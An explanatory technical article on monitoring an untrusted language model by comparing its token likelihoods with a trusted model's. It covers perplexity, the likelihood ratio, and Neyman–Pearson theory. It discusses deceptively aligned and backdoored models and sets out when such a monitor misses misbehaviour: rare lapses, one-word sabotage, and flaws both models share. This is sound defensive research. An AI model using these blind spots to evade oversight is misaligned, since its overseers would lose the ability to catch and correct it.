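# Comparing a trusted and an untrusted language model's likelihoods to flag suspicious output

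## What is compared when two models score the same text?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a piece of text. It writes by repeatedly picking a continuation and adding it to the text. It can also score text it did not write, and a high score means that the text resembles what the model would have produced. Researchers use these scores to check one model with another. An operator who worries that a powerful model may misbehave runs its output through a second, usually weaker model that the operator has reason to trust, and compares the two sets of probabilities. If the powerful model gave a passage a high probability and the weaker one gave it a very low probability, something may be wrong, or the powerful model may simply have learned more. The main difficulty of the method is telling these cases apart.

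### From next tokens to the likelihood of a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, the program either picks a token at random according to these probabilities or always takes the most probable one.

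Operators often sharpen a model's distribution before sampling from it by dividing the logits by a temperature below one. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95. Two identical models will therefore appear to differ on that word if one's probabilities are computed at temperature 0.1 and the other's at temperature 1.

The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule: multiply the probability of each token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. For a prompt x and a text y of n tokens,

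P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

This product is the likelihood of the text. It shrinks fast. In an earlier chapter of the same book, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work out the probability of "I want English food" under a very simple model of restaurant queries and get 0.000031 for four words. A 1,000-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.4 has a likelihood of about 10⁻³⁹⁸, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds anything much below 10⁻³²³ to zero. Programs therefore store the logarithm of each probability, which turns the product into a sum:

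log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The sum is the log-likelihood. It is zero for a text that the model considers certain and negative for everything else. (Logarithms here are natural ones.)

Longer texts have lower log-likelihoods just because they have more terms, so comparing texts of different lengths requires an average. Perplexity is the usual one:

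PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/n) × log P(y | x) )

A perplexity of 12 means that each token of the text was, on average, as hard to predict as each roll of a fair twelve-sided die. Researchers call a model "surprised" by text on which it has a high perplexity, though the term doesn't refer to a feeling.

### The ratio, the gap and an example

Let U be the untrusted model, the one that wrote the text, and T the trusted model that scores it. Both process the same prompt and the same text. The log-likelihood ratio is

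log P_U(y | x) − log P_T(y | x)

It is positive when U gives the text more probability than T does, zero when the two agree, and negative when T gives it more. Subtracting in this order makes a high value the alarming one. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the perplexity gap, which is also the difference of the two log-perplexities:

(1/n) × [log P_U(y | x) − log P_T(y | x)] = log PPL_T − log PPL_U

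U and T change places on the right-hand side because perplexity goes up as probability goes down.

Suppose that someone asks an AI agent to free some disk space and U answers "delete old backups". Counting each word as one token, let the probabilities be these:

| Token | P_U | P_T | P_U / P_T | log P_U − log P_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| old | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.69 |
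| backups | 0.8 | 0.004 | 200 | 5.30 |
| whole text | 0.36 | 0.0006 | 600 | 6.40 |

U assigns the text a probability 600 times as high as T does. The perplexities are about 1.4 for U and 11.9 for T, and the log-likelihood gap is 6.40 over three tokens, or 2.13 per token. The word "backups" accounts for 5.30 of the 6.40, because T had put its probability on some other noun, perhaps "logs" or "files". This ratio isn't enough to tell whether the text is sabotage. The table could look the same if U had worked out from the file listing that the backups were duplicates and T had missed it, since greater ability raises the ratio even when nothing is wrong.

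Averaging the difference over all tokens can hide a large difference on one word. If the same word appeared in a 300-token answer on which the models otherwise agreed, the sum would still be 5.30, but the average would fall to 0.018, too small to notice. One way to avoid this is to compare the models token by token. *CLEANGEN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this to defend against backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants in training and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. It computes the ratio P_U / P_T for every token and treats a token as suspicious when the ratio reaches 20. In the example, only "backups" would reach that threshold.

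A threshold, such as 20, is the score at which a system starts to flag cases. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged at that threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also raises this rate. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, caution that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. Deliberate sabotage is presumably very rare, so even a detector with a high AUROC could raise many more false alarms than real ones. Plain accuracy would be a worse measure, since a detector that never flags anything is right nearly all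 the time.

### Why the trusted model is usually the weaker one

"Trusted" and "untrusted" describe what the operators know about a model, which may differ from how it behaves. Shlegeris (2023) uses the terms in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, an essay on deploying AI systems when some of them may be deceptively aligned, meaning that they behave well only until they can get away with something else. In a reply to a reader, Shlegeris explains a trusted model as one that "we are sure" is not treating its overseers as adversaries. A well-behaved model is still untrusted if it is capable enough that nobody can rule out scheming.

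Shlegeris knew of no reliable way to establish by inspection that a capable model was not deceptive. Developers can, however, test whether a model is able to deceive. They might train it on a multiple-choice quiz about when an AI should turn on its overseers and about its own circumstances, such as how much of its code a human reads before running it, then test it on new questions. A model that still does badly is very unlikely to deceive successfully. This test clears only weak models, so operators who rely on it trust their weak models but not the strong ones, which do the work that needs checking.

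Readers of the essay raised two objections to the test. The first was that it measures what a model can work out in one forward pass (a single run of the network, which yields one token), while a model trained by trial and error might learn to spread its planning over many passes. Shlegeris accepted this and agreed that the argument fails if models get private scratchpads that people cannot interpret. The second was that models learn from human writing, which is full of people concealing their aims, so a model could copy deceptive behaviour that it would be too weak to invent. That seems right, but T does less when it scores text than it would in most jobs. It writes nothing and takes no action, so it could do harm only by giving bad text too high a probability.

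Backdoor researchers often don't require a fully trusted model. Li and colleagues consider a provably clean reference model (their term for the scoring model) impractical, and require only that the same attacker has not compromised both models. This requirement matters because if T has the same backdoor as U, both models assign the planted text a high probability, and the ratio does not flag it.

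### A likelihood is not a verdict

The operator could also show T the prompt and U's output, ask whether the output looks suspicious, and act on the reply. Shlegeris describes something like this, with a trusted model reviewing each command that an agent proposes and sending some of them to a human. A likelihood score instead measures how expected the wording is. To get it, the operator runs T over U's output as if T were writing it and reads off the probability of each token. A rare surname raises T's perplexity even when it is harmless, while a threat in stock phrases may hardly change it. Gorbett and Jana (2026) note in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* that the scorer can likewise penalise a paraphrased answer for its phrasing when the content is fine.

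Linguists have compared reading a model's probabilities with asking it questions, to find out what grammar it has learned. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares direct probabilities with three ways of asking the model about a sentence. According to the summary of this work in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026), weaker models do much worse when researchers ask them than when researchers read their probabilities.

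Pasternak's experiment used 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is stressed. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. Comparing the sentences' probabilities identified the right one more often than chance for all seventeen models tested, which ranged from 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, while small models did badly when asked to choose between the sentences. But several of the larger models, most clearly in Google's Gemma 4 family, did far better when asked than when their probabilities were compared. Pasternak attributes this to models seldom writing a word in capitals or bold unprompted, so both sentences start out improbable, which obscures the difference between them. A follow-up supports this explanation: when random symbols replaced the usual emphasis, both methods got worse, and the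 probability comparison declined more.

A small T is probably better at scoring text than at answering questions, which helps a monitor, but odd formatting will disturb its scores, and the advantage may disappear as trusted models grow. The operator can't get the score by asking T how likely it finds a text. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song et al., 2025) tested 21 open models and found no evidence that a model's answers reflect its own probabilities any better than they reflect those of a nearly identical model.

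Gorbett and Jana ran the comparison closest to monitoring. One model answers a question and a second, the verifier, scores the answer. If the first model wrongly says that America entered the Second World War in 1942, a good verifier gives "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the verifier's perplexity separated wrong answers from right ones with a mean AUROC of 0.749. Asking the same verifiers whether the answer was correct gave 0.518, barely better than chance. On school arithmetic problems, the two methods performed about equally, at 0.623 and 0.603. None of the models was larger than 8 billion parameters, and the verifier was always at least as accurate as the model it checked, so this was an easier setting than a weak trusted model scoring a strong untrusted one.

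### What the comparison needs

Computing either the trusted model T's perplexity or the ratio requires T's token probabilities, which operators have if they run T on their own machines. The ratio also requires token probabilities from the untrusted model, U. A company that built U can record these as U generates text, but an outsider who uses U through a commercial service may see only the finished text, and can then compute only T's perplexity.

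Scoring a text takes little computation. T can score a finished text in a single forward pass because all the tokens are already there and the network can process every position together, whereas writing the text takes one pass per token because each token depends on the ones before it. Li and colleagues have T score the text while U is still writing it. U produces four tokens, T scores all four in one pass, and U continues if none looks suspicious.

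The models also need compatible tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. If U treats "backups" as one token and T splits it into "back" and "ups", T has no single probability to compare with U's 0.8, and their per-token averages divide by different token counts. Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models with the same tokenizer. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that tokenization differences shifted measured perplexity by up to 21.6 percent across 19 models. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by building their reference model from a model that shares U's tokenizer.

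## What does statistical theory say the ratio can detect?

*On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) proves that when an observation came from one of two known sources, comparing its probabilities under the two is the best way to tell which produced it. The theorem applies directly to P_U / P_T, so the ratio is the best test of whether U or T wrote a text. But the operator already knows that U wrote it. How useful the ratio is for detecting harm depends on how much U and T would differ if U were behaving well.

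### The best test between two known sources

A test can go wrong by raising a false alarm or by missing a real case. Neyman and Pearson compare these errors to those of a court, which can convict the innocent or acquit the guilty, and they leave the investigator to decide which error matters more. They hold the rate of false alarms fixed and then look for the test that misses the fewest real cases.

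Let p₀(y) be the probability of an observation y if the ordinary explanation is true, and p₁(y) its probability if the alternative is true. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test flags y whenever

p₁(y) / p₀(y) ≥ k

The number k sets the false positive rate. No test with an equal or lower rate catches more of the cases that come from p₁.

To see why, suppose the false-alarm rate has a fixed limit. Flagging a particular text y adds p₀(y) to the false-alarm rate and p₁(y) to the detection rate, so the best test flags the texts with the highest ratio p₁(y)/p₀(y) first and stops at the limit. Another test with the same false-alarm rate has to leave out some texts above the cut-off k and flag others below it. Each swap lowers the detection rate without changing the false-alarm rate. The 1933 paper's proof uses the same exchange, with regions of a space of possible samples in place of individual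 texts.

With P_U as p₁ and P_T as p₀, the ratio P_U / P_T is the best possible test of "U wrote this" against "T wrote this", provided that both sets of probabilities use the settings, such as temperature, at which the models write. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) applies the lemma in this way to test whether a model or a person wrote a text. Exact probabilities for human writing are not available, so a second model is used to approximate them. An operator with access to both U and T has exact probabilities for both.

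By the lemma, the best test for harmful output uses a different ratio, the probability of the text under bad behaviour divided by its probability under honest behaviour. The operator knows neither probability. Bad behaviour also takes more than one form, and Neyman and Pearson showed that the best test against one alternative may be a poor test against another. For instance, a statistician should flag samples with a high mean to check whether a population's average has risen, and samples with a low mean to check whether it has fallen, so no single test is best against both. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) calls such "composite" problems subtler and more typical of practice.

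### Why the alarm does not rest at zero

Suppose that nothing is wrong and U simply writes, text after text. The average of the log-likelihood ratio over its output is

D(U‖T) = Σ P_U(y | x) × log [ P_U(y | x) / P_T(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over every text y that U could write in reply to the prompt x. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from U to T, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The proof, which Nowak (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing and KL Divergence*, gives in a few lines, uses the fact that the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. The average of P_T / P_U over U's output is at most one, because it adds up probabilities that T assigns. The average of log(P_T / P_U) is therefore at most log 1, which is zero, and turning the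 fraction over reverses the sign.

In the disk-space example, U gave "delete" a probability of 0.9 and T gave it 0.6. If the only other possible first word is "remove", the divergence at that position is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The log ratio is negative when U writes "remove", but it is positive on average, even though both words are harmless.

For real models the resting level can be of similar size. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025), a study that maps how models reason, scored the same reasoning texts with Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and got perplexities from 1.42 to 1.96, a range it treats as narrow. In log terms, that is a perplexity gap of up to 0.32 per token. Over a 300-token answer the gap adds up to 97, a likelihood ratio of about 10⁴², whereas the suspicious word "backups" contributed only 5.30.

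The same gap is enough to identify the writer from a short passage. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give a rule of thumb, derived from Stein's lemma, that the number of samples needed is roughly the logarithm of one over the tolerable error rate, divided by the divergence. At 0.32 per token, about 43 tokens would reduce the chance of mistaking T's writing for U's to one in a million. The rule assumes that tokens are independent, which is not true of real text. A huge ratio on a page of U's output may therefore be only strong evidence that U wrote it.

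An operator can measure the resting level on harmless output and subtract it. That removes the average, but the ratio also varies from one text to the next, and it tends to be highest where U has learned something that T has not. Nowak's formula for text from any third source q helps to explain this. Over a long text, the ratio per token settles near

D(q‖T) − D(q‖U)

which is positive if U is the better model of q. When q is human language, this is how researchers compare the quality of language models. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, treat the ratio of two models' perplexities on the same language as their "performance gap". A method of text generation called contrastive decoding even relies on it, favouring words that a strong model finds much likelier than a weak one does. As an alarm, the ratio would go off at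 some of those words.

### Separating bad behaviour from ability

To see what an alarm could pick up, imagine that U tosses a weighted coin before answering a prompt. With probability e it behaves badly and draws its text from a distribution B. Otherwise it draws from H, the honest behaviour of a model with all of U's abilities. Writing U, T, H and B for the probability that each gives to the text in question,

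U = (1 − e)H + eB

H need not be zero for a harmful text, since an honest model can delete the wrong files by mistake. The log-likelihood ratio then splits in two:

log(U/T) = log(H/T) + log(U/H)

The term log(H/T) is the honest difference, which comes from the capability gap and from differences in style and training data. It would be the same if U never misbehaved. The operator wants log(U/H), and dividing the mixture by H shows what is in it:

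U/H = (1 − e) + e × (B/H)

This increases with B/H for any e above zero, so ranking texts by U/H puts them in the same order as ranking them by B/H, which the lemma shows is the best ratio for telling bad behaviour from honest behaviour. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, proved a more general version for particle physics, where researchers want to separate a signal from a background but only have samples that mix the two. The best classifier for telling two mixtures apart is also the best for telling signal from background, provided that the mixtures contain them in different proportions, even if those proportions are unknown.

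This is very attractive for a monitor because the operator doesn't have to describe the bad behaviour in advance or guess how common it is. U's own probabilities already reflect both. But the operator does need H, and T is only a substitute for it.

Physicists have the same trouble when they look for unknown particles by comparing their data with a template of the expected background alone. *Accurate and robust methods for direct background estimation in resonant anomaly detection* (2024) notes that, when the data contain no signal, a classifier guesses at random only if the template matches the data exactly. With any mismatch, the classifier can learn the template's faults. A weaker T corresponds to a template with a large and uneven mismatch.

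Three invented cases show why the sizes of the two terms matter. In the first, U correctly answers a hard question that T would hardly ever get right. In the second, U produces a harmful text in a lapse that happens one time in a thousand. In the third, U produces the same text after a backdoor trigger in the prompt that makes it behave badly every time. For simplicity, T matches the honest model exactly in the two harmful cases.

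| Output | e | H | B | U | T | U/T | log(H/T) | log(U/H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good answer | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00999 | 0.000001 | about 10,000 | 9.21 | −0.001 |
| bad, rare lapse | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | about 2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| bad, triggered | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0 | 6.91 |

The good answer gets the highest ratio of the three, so any threshold low enough to catch the triggered output also flags the good answer. The rare lapse, at a ratio of 2, can't be distinguished from ordinary differences in wording. If the operator had H, U/H would rank the outputs correctly, with 0.999 for the good answer, 2 for the lapse and 1,000 for the triggered output. The theorem about rankings applies to U/H, and replacing H with T adds an error of 9.21 to a signal of 0.69, both measured in natural-log units.

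### What rarity costs

Bad behaviour is harder to see when it is rare because U's probability for a bad text includes the factor e. Since U is at least eB,

log(U/H) ≥ log(B/H) − log(1/e)

For e = 0.001 the deduction is 6.9. In the example, log(B/H) is also 6.9, so the two cancel, and the remaining 0.69 comes from the honest part of the mixture. For U/H to reach 20, the text must be 20 times as likely under bad behaviour as under honest behaviour if e is 1, and about 19,000 times as likely if e is 0.001.

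The deduction applies once per output, however long the output is. It falls mostly on the tokens where the bad behaviour begins, because once U has started a text that only B would produce, its later tokens follow B almost entirely. A long and peculiar piece of misbehaviour can therefore be much more likely under U than under H, even when such misbehaviour is rare. If log(B/H) averages 0.1 per token over 300 tokens, it totals 30, and 23 remains after the deduction. Sabotage that takes a single word, such as "backups", has few tokens over which the difference can add up. Length helps less when T is used in place of H, because the honest difference adds up over the same tokens.

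Averaging over many outputs doesn't help much with rare lapses either. Misbehaviour raises the average of log(U/H) by at most e × D(B‖H). If D(B‖H) is 6.9 and e is 0.001, the increase is at most 0.007 for a whole output, whereas the resting difference in the Llama comparison is up to 0.32 for a single token.

By this calculation, a backdoor is a favourable case for detection. The attacker wants the trigger to work reliably, so e is close to 1 on prompts that contain it, and there is almost nothing to deduct. An honest model may also be very unlikely to write the planted text, which makes B/H very large. Even then, T has to be fairly close to U in ability on the subject, or gaps in T's knowledge will produce equally high ratios on good answers.

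Misbehaviour without a trigger is hard to detect if U misbehaves only occasionally, on prompts that look like any others. But e is the frequency of bad behaviour on a particular prompt, so a model that misbehaves once in a million conversations can still have a high e in that one. If such a model misbehaves nearly every time a certain situation arises, the situation acts as a trigger. Deliberate misbehaviour can therefore be easier to catch than the overall rate suggests, while a model that misbehaves at random may go undetected.

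### Flaws that both models share

So far T has been free of the bad behaviour. Suppose instead that T is as able as U but also behaves badly, with frequency f, so that T = (1 − f)H + fB. Writing L for B/H, the ratio becomes

U/T = (1 − e + eL) / (1 − f + fL)

which is the formula that Metodiev and colleagues derive for two mixtures. If e equals f, the top and bottom are identical and the ratio is exactly 1 for every text, harmful or not. If U has the flaw more often than T, the ratio does rise with L, but it can never exceed e/f. A trigger that makes U misbehave every time and T half the time produces a ratio of at most 2, however blatant the output. If T has the flaw more often than U, the ranking turns upside down and the worst outputs get the lowest scores.

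Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) used this cancellation deliberately in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They worked with bacterial DNA, where general properties of the sequences had distorted a single model's scores. They trained a second model on sequences with random changes, so that it learned the general properties and little else, and took the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. The ratio cancels whatever both models capture equally well and leaves the patterns specific to the bacteria of interest.

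In a monitor, the same subtraction removes evidence of flaws that U and T share. If both learned from the same web pages to recommend an insecure way of storing passwords, both assign that advice a normal likelihood, and neither the ratio nor T's perplexity will flag it. A T from another developer, trained on other data, would be less likely to share the flaw, but it would also differ from U in many harmless ways, each of which adds to log(H/T).

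### A better comparison model

The ideal trusted model is a clean one with the same abilities as U. Then T equals H, the honest difference is zero for every text, and the ratio reflects only the bad behaviour. Researchers can create this situation in an experiment by planting a backdoor in a copy of a clean model. Outside the laboratory, such a trusted model is seldom available, because operators can't rule out deception in a model as strong as U. An operator who had one would naturally use it instead of U.

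The nearest substitute is an earlier version of U. Developers usually train a base model on a large amount of text and then fine-tune it, and the suspicion may concern only the fine-tuning. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the base model as a proxy for unusual data and points out that many practitioners already have both versions.

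Some evidence suggests that the honest difference between these versions can be small even after a large gain in ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On two problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, each version wrote 16 solutions. The base model's perplexity on the trained version's solutions matched the lower end of its perplexity on its own solutions, so the trained model mostly wrote solutions that were already likely under the base. Two problems are a very small sample, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked perplexities on several benchmarks during training and likewise found that models increasingly wrote answers with low perplexity under the base.

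How far fine-tuning moves a model from its base depends on the type of training. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) ranked the tokens that fine-tuned models wrote by how likely the base model considered them. Models trained by reinforcement learning had moved much less than models trained to imitate example answers. One 14-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored 55.7 on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 13.0 for its base. This is encouraging for monitoring, because a weaker T that resembles the base model in this way won't necessarily assign much lower probability to better answers.

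It may not last as training methods change. *SAGE* (2026) presents a form of reinforcement learning that pushes a model to explore unusual lines of reasoning. On two AIME geometry problems, with 64 solutions from each model, its variants produced more solutions of very high perplexity under the base model than standard training did, as intended. A monitor that used the base model as T would be more likely to flag those solutions, including the correct ones. All these experiments also used models far smaller than the strongest ones now in use, so they don't show how far a frontier model moves from its base.

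An earlier version of U is useful for comparison because it shares so much with U, but it also shares any flaw that U acquired before the two versions diverged. If the bad behaviour came from the original training text, or if an attacker had already tampered with the base model, e and f may be nearly equal, which would keep the ratio close to 1.

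## Why can one model's perplexity mislead, and does a second model help?

The simplest alarm flags anything to which a single model assigns low probability. Researchers have long tried this on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the model's training data. It failed in ways that also affect perplexity, and many of the fixes compare two models. These comparisons usually work much better, provided the second model is a good guide to what the unusual data will look like.

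### Flagging what is improbable

A neural network is more likely to go wrong on inputs unlike those it learned from. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, studied this link with a network that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines, and proposed a way to measure how novel an input is. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the resulting rule. The operator estimates the probability density of the training data and treats any input below a threshold as an outlier, with the threshold set so that, say, 95 percent of ordinary data pass. (Density is probability per unit of length or volume, and takes the place of probability when measurements are continuous.)

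Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that likelihoods from modern image models can be a poor guide to whether an image resembles the training data. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow then gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to the photographs it had learned from.

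Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.46 bits per dimension and pictures of house numbers scored 2.39, which correspond to perplexities of about 11 and 5.2. Bits per dimension is the average negative log-likelihood, in base 2, of each value in the image. An image contains 3,072 values, so the likelihoods of whole images differed by a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴. Models trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits (MNIST), at 1.83 bits against 2.96 for clothing. The problem also appeared in PixelCNN, which generates an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model generates text token by token.

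Averaging five separately trained models did not help, and the gap was present throughout training. The gap appeared in only one direction, since a model trained on SVHN's house numbers did not assign CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods. Single-colour images had the highest likelihoods of all, at 0.589 bits. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixel values have about the same average but vary less. Making images greyer, which reduces the variation, raised their likelihood further.

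### Why strange data can be likelier than ordinary data

All of this can happen even when the model has no fault, as Zhang and Wischik (2022) show with a small example in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Suppose ordinary data follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the model has learned this curve perfectly. The unusual data follow a narrower curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of, say, 0.1. Nearly all of them fall close to zero, where the ordinary curve is highest, so the model gives them a higher density than it gives most ordinary data. A rule that flags low density then has an AUROC of 0.06.

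An AUROC near zero means that the score separates the two groups well but ranks them backwards, so a random unusual case nearly always looks less suspicious than a random ordinary one. An uninformative score would give 0.5. Reversing the rule would turn 0.06 into 0.94, but the operator would have to know in advance that the unusual data vary less. If their standard deviation were 10, the original rule would score 0.94 and the reversed one 0.06.

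The likelihood ratio scores 0.94 in both cases because it also uses the second curve. With the narrow curve, the values likelier under the unusual source than under the ordinary one are those within 0.22 of zero. Flagging them catches 97 percent of the unusual data and wrongly flags 17 percent of the ordinary data.

Data with many dimensions make the problem worse. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives the example of many independent trials that each succeed 75 percent of the time. If a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But so many sequences have roughly 75 heads that practically every run produces one of them. Similarly, an image of a single colour or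 a text that repeats one phrase can have a higher likelihood than typical samples, even though the model would almost never produce it.

This suggests flagging inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood, which doesn't require a second model. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes a test of this kind, although its results varied drastically between models on the same pairs of datasets. The test would catch the repeated phrase but miss harmful text that is about as predictable as ordinary text, and a fluent model's harmful text would normally be that predictable.

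Language adds a further difficulty because much of it is repetitive. A low perplexity can mean that a model saw a text in training or only that the text is easy to predict. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) addresses this ambiguity to identify a model's training texts. It corrects the likelihood by the model's predictive entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about each next token before seeing it. This correction separates the two explanations better than likelihood alone, again by accounting for how high a score to expect.

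### Removing the background

Ren and colleagues found that the misleading likelihoods in the clothing and digit images largely reflected how much of each image was black. The share of empty pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood, and digits scored higher because they have more empty space than clothes. In bacterial DNA, the likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, which ranges from 16.5 to 75 percent across bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a species is new.

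Their remedy, as the previous section described, was to compare the main model with a background model trained on randomly altered data. To justify it, they treated each input x as a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S, and assumed that the two are independent. With M for the main model and M₀ for the background model, the log-likelihood ratio is

log M(x) − log M₀(x) = [log M(x_B) − log M₀(x_B)] + [log M(x_S) − log M₀(x_S)]

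If both models have learned the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero, leaving the second. This doesn't require deciding which pixels or letters belong to which part.

Each letter or pixel value in M₀'s training data had a fixed chance, usually 10 to 20 percent, of changing to a random alternative. On images, AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

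The DNA test was harder and more realistic. A model trained on ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 had to detect 250-letter fragments from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The ratio raised AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. But at a threshold that caught 80 percent of the new bacteria, it also flagged 47 percent of the known ones. Detection was worse for new classes that were genetically closer to the known ones, which is discouraging for anyone trying to spot small departures from normal behaviour.

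The ratio's performance depends heavily on how the background model is trained. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with several ways of damaging the background model's training images. The ratio's AUROC on house numbers was 0.947 with blurred images and 0.050 with random perturbations, even though Ren and colleagues had succeeded with random changes of their own. When the house numbers were 80 percent brighter than normal, the AUROC with blurred images fell to 0.312. Values below 0.5 mean that the ratio, like a single model's likelihood, can rank cases backwards.

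### The second model as a guess about what is unusual

Zhang and Wischik argue that the ratio is the principled method, and that flagging low likelihood is a special case of it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for telling unusual data from ordinary data is p_out(x) / p_in(x), where p_in is the ordinary source and p_out the unusual one. Since p_out is rarely available, every method puts something in its place, which they call an OOD proxy. They show that several existing methods differ mainly in this choice:

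| Stand-in for the unusual source | What it assumes about unusual data |
|---|---|
| a constant | spread evenly over everything possible |
| a model of a broad image collection | ordinary images of any kind |
| a model of damaged training data | same background, different content |
| a general-purpose file compressor | the simpler the data, the likelier |
| a model that sees only small patches | same local texture, different overall form |

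Bishop's rule uses a constant in place of the distribution of abnormal data. Using only the trusted model's perplexity does the same for text. This assumes that harmful output is spread evenly over all possible strings of tokens, which is unrealistic because almost all such strings are gibberish and a capable model's harmful output is not. The ratio P_U / P_T replaces the constant with the untrusted model's distribution, which favours fluent text. But P_U is still an imperfect estimate of the distribution of harmful output, because the untrusted model mostly behaves well and so gives much of its probability to harmless text.

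### A base model as the guess

Zhang and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) reasoned that a base language model is trained on such a wide range of text that it can serve as a proxy for human language in general. A copy fine-tuned on one kind of text then represents the ordinary data. Their score divides an input's probability under the base model by its probability under the fine-tuned one, and a high value marks the input as unusual.

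With the fine-tuned model as U and the base as T, this is P_T / P_U, the inverse of the ratio a monitor would use, so it ranks texts in the opposite order. They wanted to detect inputs outside U's specialty, so they flagged text to which U assigned a lower probability than T did. A monitor instead looks for text to which U assigns a much higher probability than T does.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on text from an unrelated source ("far" OOD), on requests of an unfamiliar type from the same domain ("near" OOD) and on spam. These are the AUROCs with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, when the fine-tuning used only ordinary data:

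| Ordinary data | Unusual data | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (short inference problems) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD (requests to an assistant) | other requests | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS (requests to an assistant) | weather and restaurant requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
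| CLINC150 (requests of 150 types) | other requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| ordinary text messages | spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |
| ordinary SpamAssassin emails | spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| ordinary Enron emails | spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |

The first row shows that the image paradox also occurs in text. A film-review sentence looked more suspicious than a newsgroup post in fewer than one pair in a hundred, because the posts are far longer and every extra token lowers the likelihood. Reversing the rule would have fixed that row but failed on the third, where the film reviews are longer.

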